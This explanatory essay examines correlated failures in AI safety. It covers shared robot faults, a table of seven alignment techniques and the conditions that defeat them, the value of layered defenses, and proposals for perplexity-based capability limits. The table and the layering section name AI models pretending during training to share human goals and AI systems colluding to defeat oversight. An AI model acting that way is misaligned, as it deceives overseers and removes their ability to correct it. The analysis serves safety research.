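A manufacturer could measure how often two robots that share a model also share faults by testing both on the same scenes. If each robot fails in 4% of the scenes and their failures are independent, both will fail in 0.16%. A joint rate near 4% would mean that the two robots fail in almost all the same scenes. The test should include a pair of robots running different models, because some scenes are hard for any robot.

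The harm from a shared fault also depends on the robot's other controls. A separate safety controller can stop an arm that moves too fast, even if the model that planned the movement made the same mistake on every arm in the factory, but it may not detect that the arm is packing the wrong part. Google could release a new model to a few robots of each kind first, since a trial on arms alone might miss a fault that makes only humanoids fall.

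### Seven safety methods and the conditions that defeat them

AI developers also share methods for making models behave as intended, which researchers call alignment techniques. They often combine several so that one can work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven techniques would fail under the same conditions:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
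- **AI feedback.** Another model supplies the ratings, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate.** Two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty and adjust it.
- **Scientist AI.** Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
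- **Iterated amplification.** A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and training then builds their combined ability into a stronger one.

The table lists the seven conditions and the techniques that Dung and Mai judged vulnerable to each:

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
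| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to share human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
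| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. They are also the easiest to add to current models, so companies are likely to combine the techniques whose weaknesses overlap most. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, the last in the table. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining those two, though nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

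This theoretical assessment, which its authors call exploratory, is based on reasoning about each technique, not on experiments. Some entries are open to dispute. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as free of the risks of pretence and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also omits how likely each condition is. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different models, so a shared entry is a reason to test them together, not a measured correlation.

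### Why added layers lose value

Dung and Mai illustrate the value of layering safety techniques with an example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

As in the beta-factor model, even a rare common cause removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, such as a model that has learned to pretend during training. The chance of failure can't be less than 1%, however well the techniques work otherwise. Adding an eleventh technique that works half the time under that condition would cut the risk to about 0.5%. Adding ten more that all fail under it would leave the risk almost unchanged.

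A technique with a different weakness can therefore be worth adding even if it is less reliable alone. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case current ones stop working, much as NIST chose backup encryption algorithms. A reserve technique helps only if developers can adopt it in time. Scientist AI would need a new way of training models, so a company could not start using it immediately after discovering a problem.

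### Why companies still benefit from common methods

If every AI company invented its own safety methods and tests, the results would be hard to compare. One company might report that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests and another that its model refused 80%, but the second company's requests could have been harder. Huang and colleagues ran the same four attacks against seven MCP applications, so buyers could at least see that the products differed. Regulators also need comparable evidence to decide whether a company has met a requirement.

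Companies that use the same method can also learn from each other's failures. Suppose ten companies use a training technique with a hidden flaw, and each would take ten months on average to discover it alone. If each has the same constant chance of finding it, the first company will do so after about one month on average. If it tells the others, all ten can start looking for a repair then; otherwise, the others will go on using the flawed technique for months.

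This requires companies to agree, before an incident, on which failures to report, whom to tell and how quickly. A report also needs enough detail for another company to repeat the test on its own model. When EDF found cracks at Civaux 1, it could tell inspectors which welds to examine at other reactors. A report that a model "behaved unexpectedly" would not give other AI companies anything that specific to check.

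Sharing details of a flaw too widely could help attackers before a repair is ready. An incident team could first send the details to the affected developers and publish a fuller account later, as security researchers commonly do. If two different repairs work, some developers could use one and some the other, which would reduce the risk that a mistake in one repair affects everybody.

Developers may also learn to pass a common test without making their models safer, so companies and outside evaluators need additional tests that differ from it.

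### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI development based on perplexity, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in ability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

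Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a capability limit would set a perplexity that models must not go below without further safeguards.

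A computer can calculate the measure without human graders. Companies can also track it during training instead of waiting for a finished product, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds.

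That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or planning without making it much better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model in ways that barely changed its perplexity. If every company did this, they would all be making the kinds of improvements that the common measure detects least, while still reporting that they were within the limit.

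Even an honest comparison of models needs a detailed specification. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the same page of text. If one divides the page into 250 tokens, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other divides it into 200, its perplexity is 2⁵, or 32, although both predicted the page equally well. A standard could avoid this by scoring predictions per character. It would also have to specify the text, since a model may predict computer code well and poetry badly. That text would have to be kept out of training data so that models cannot memorise it.

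A limit based only on the computing power used in training can miss some of the most capable models. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, because better algorithms now get more from the same computing power.

Perplexity would work better as one of several triggers for a safety review. A model could need review if it crossed the perplexity limit, used a large amount of computing power or performed above a set level on difficult tasks. This would cause more unnecessary reviews than a single limit, but a company could not avoid review just by improving its model in a way that one measure misses. The task tests would need to be replaced regularly, and some should stay secret until companies finish training.
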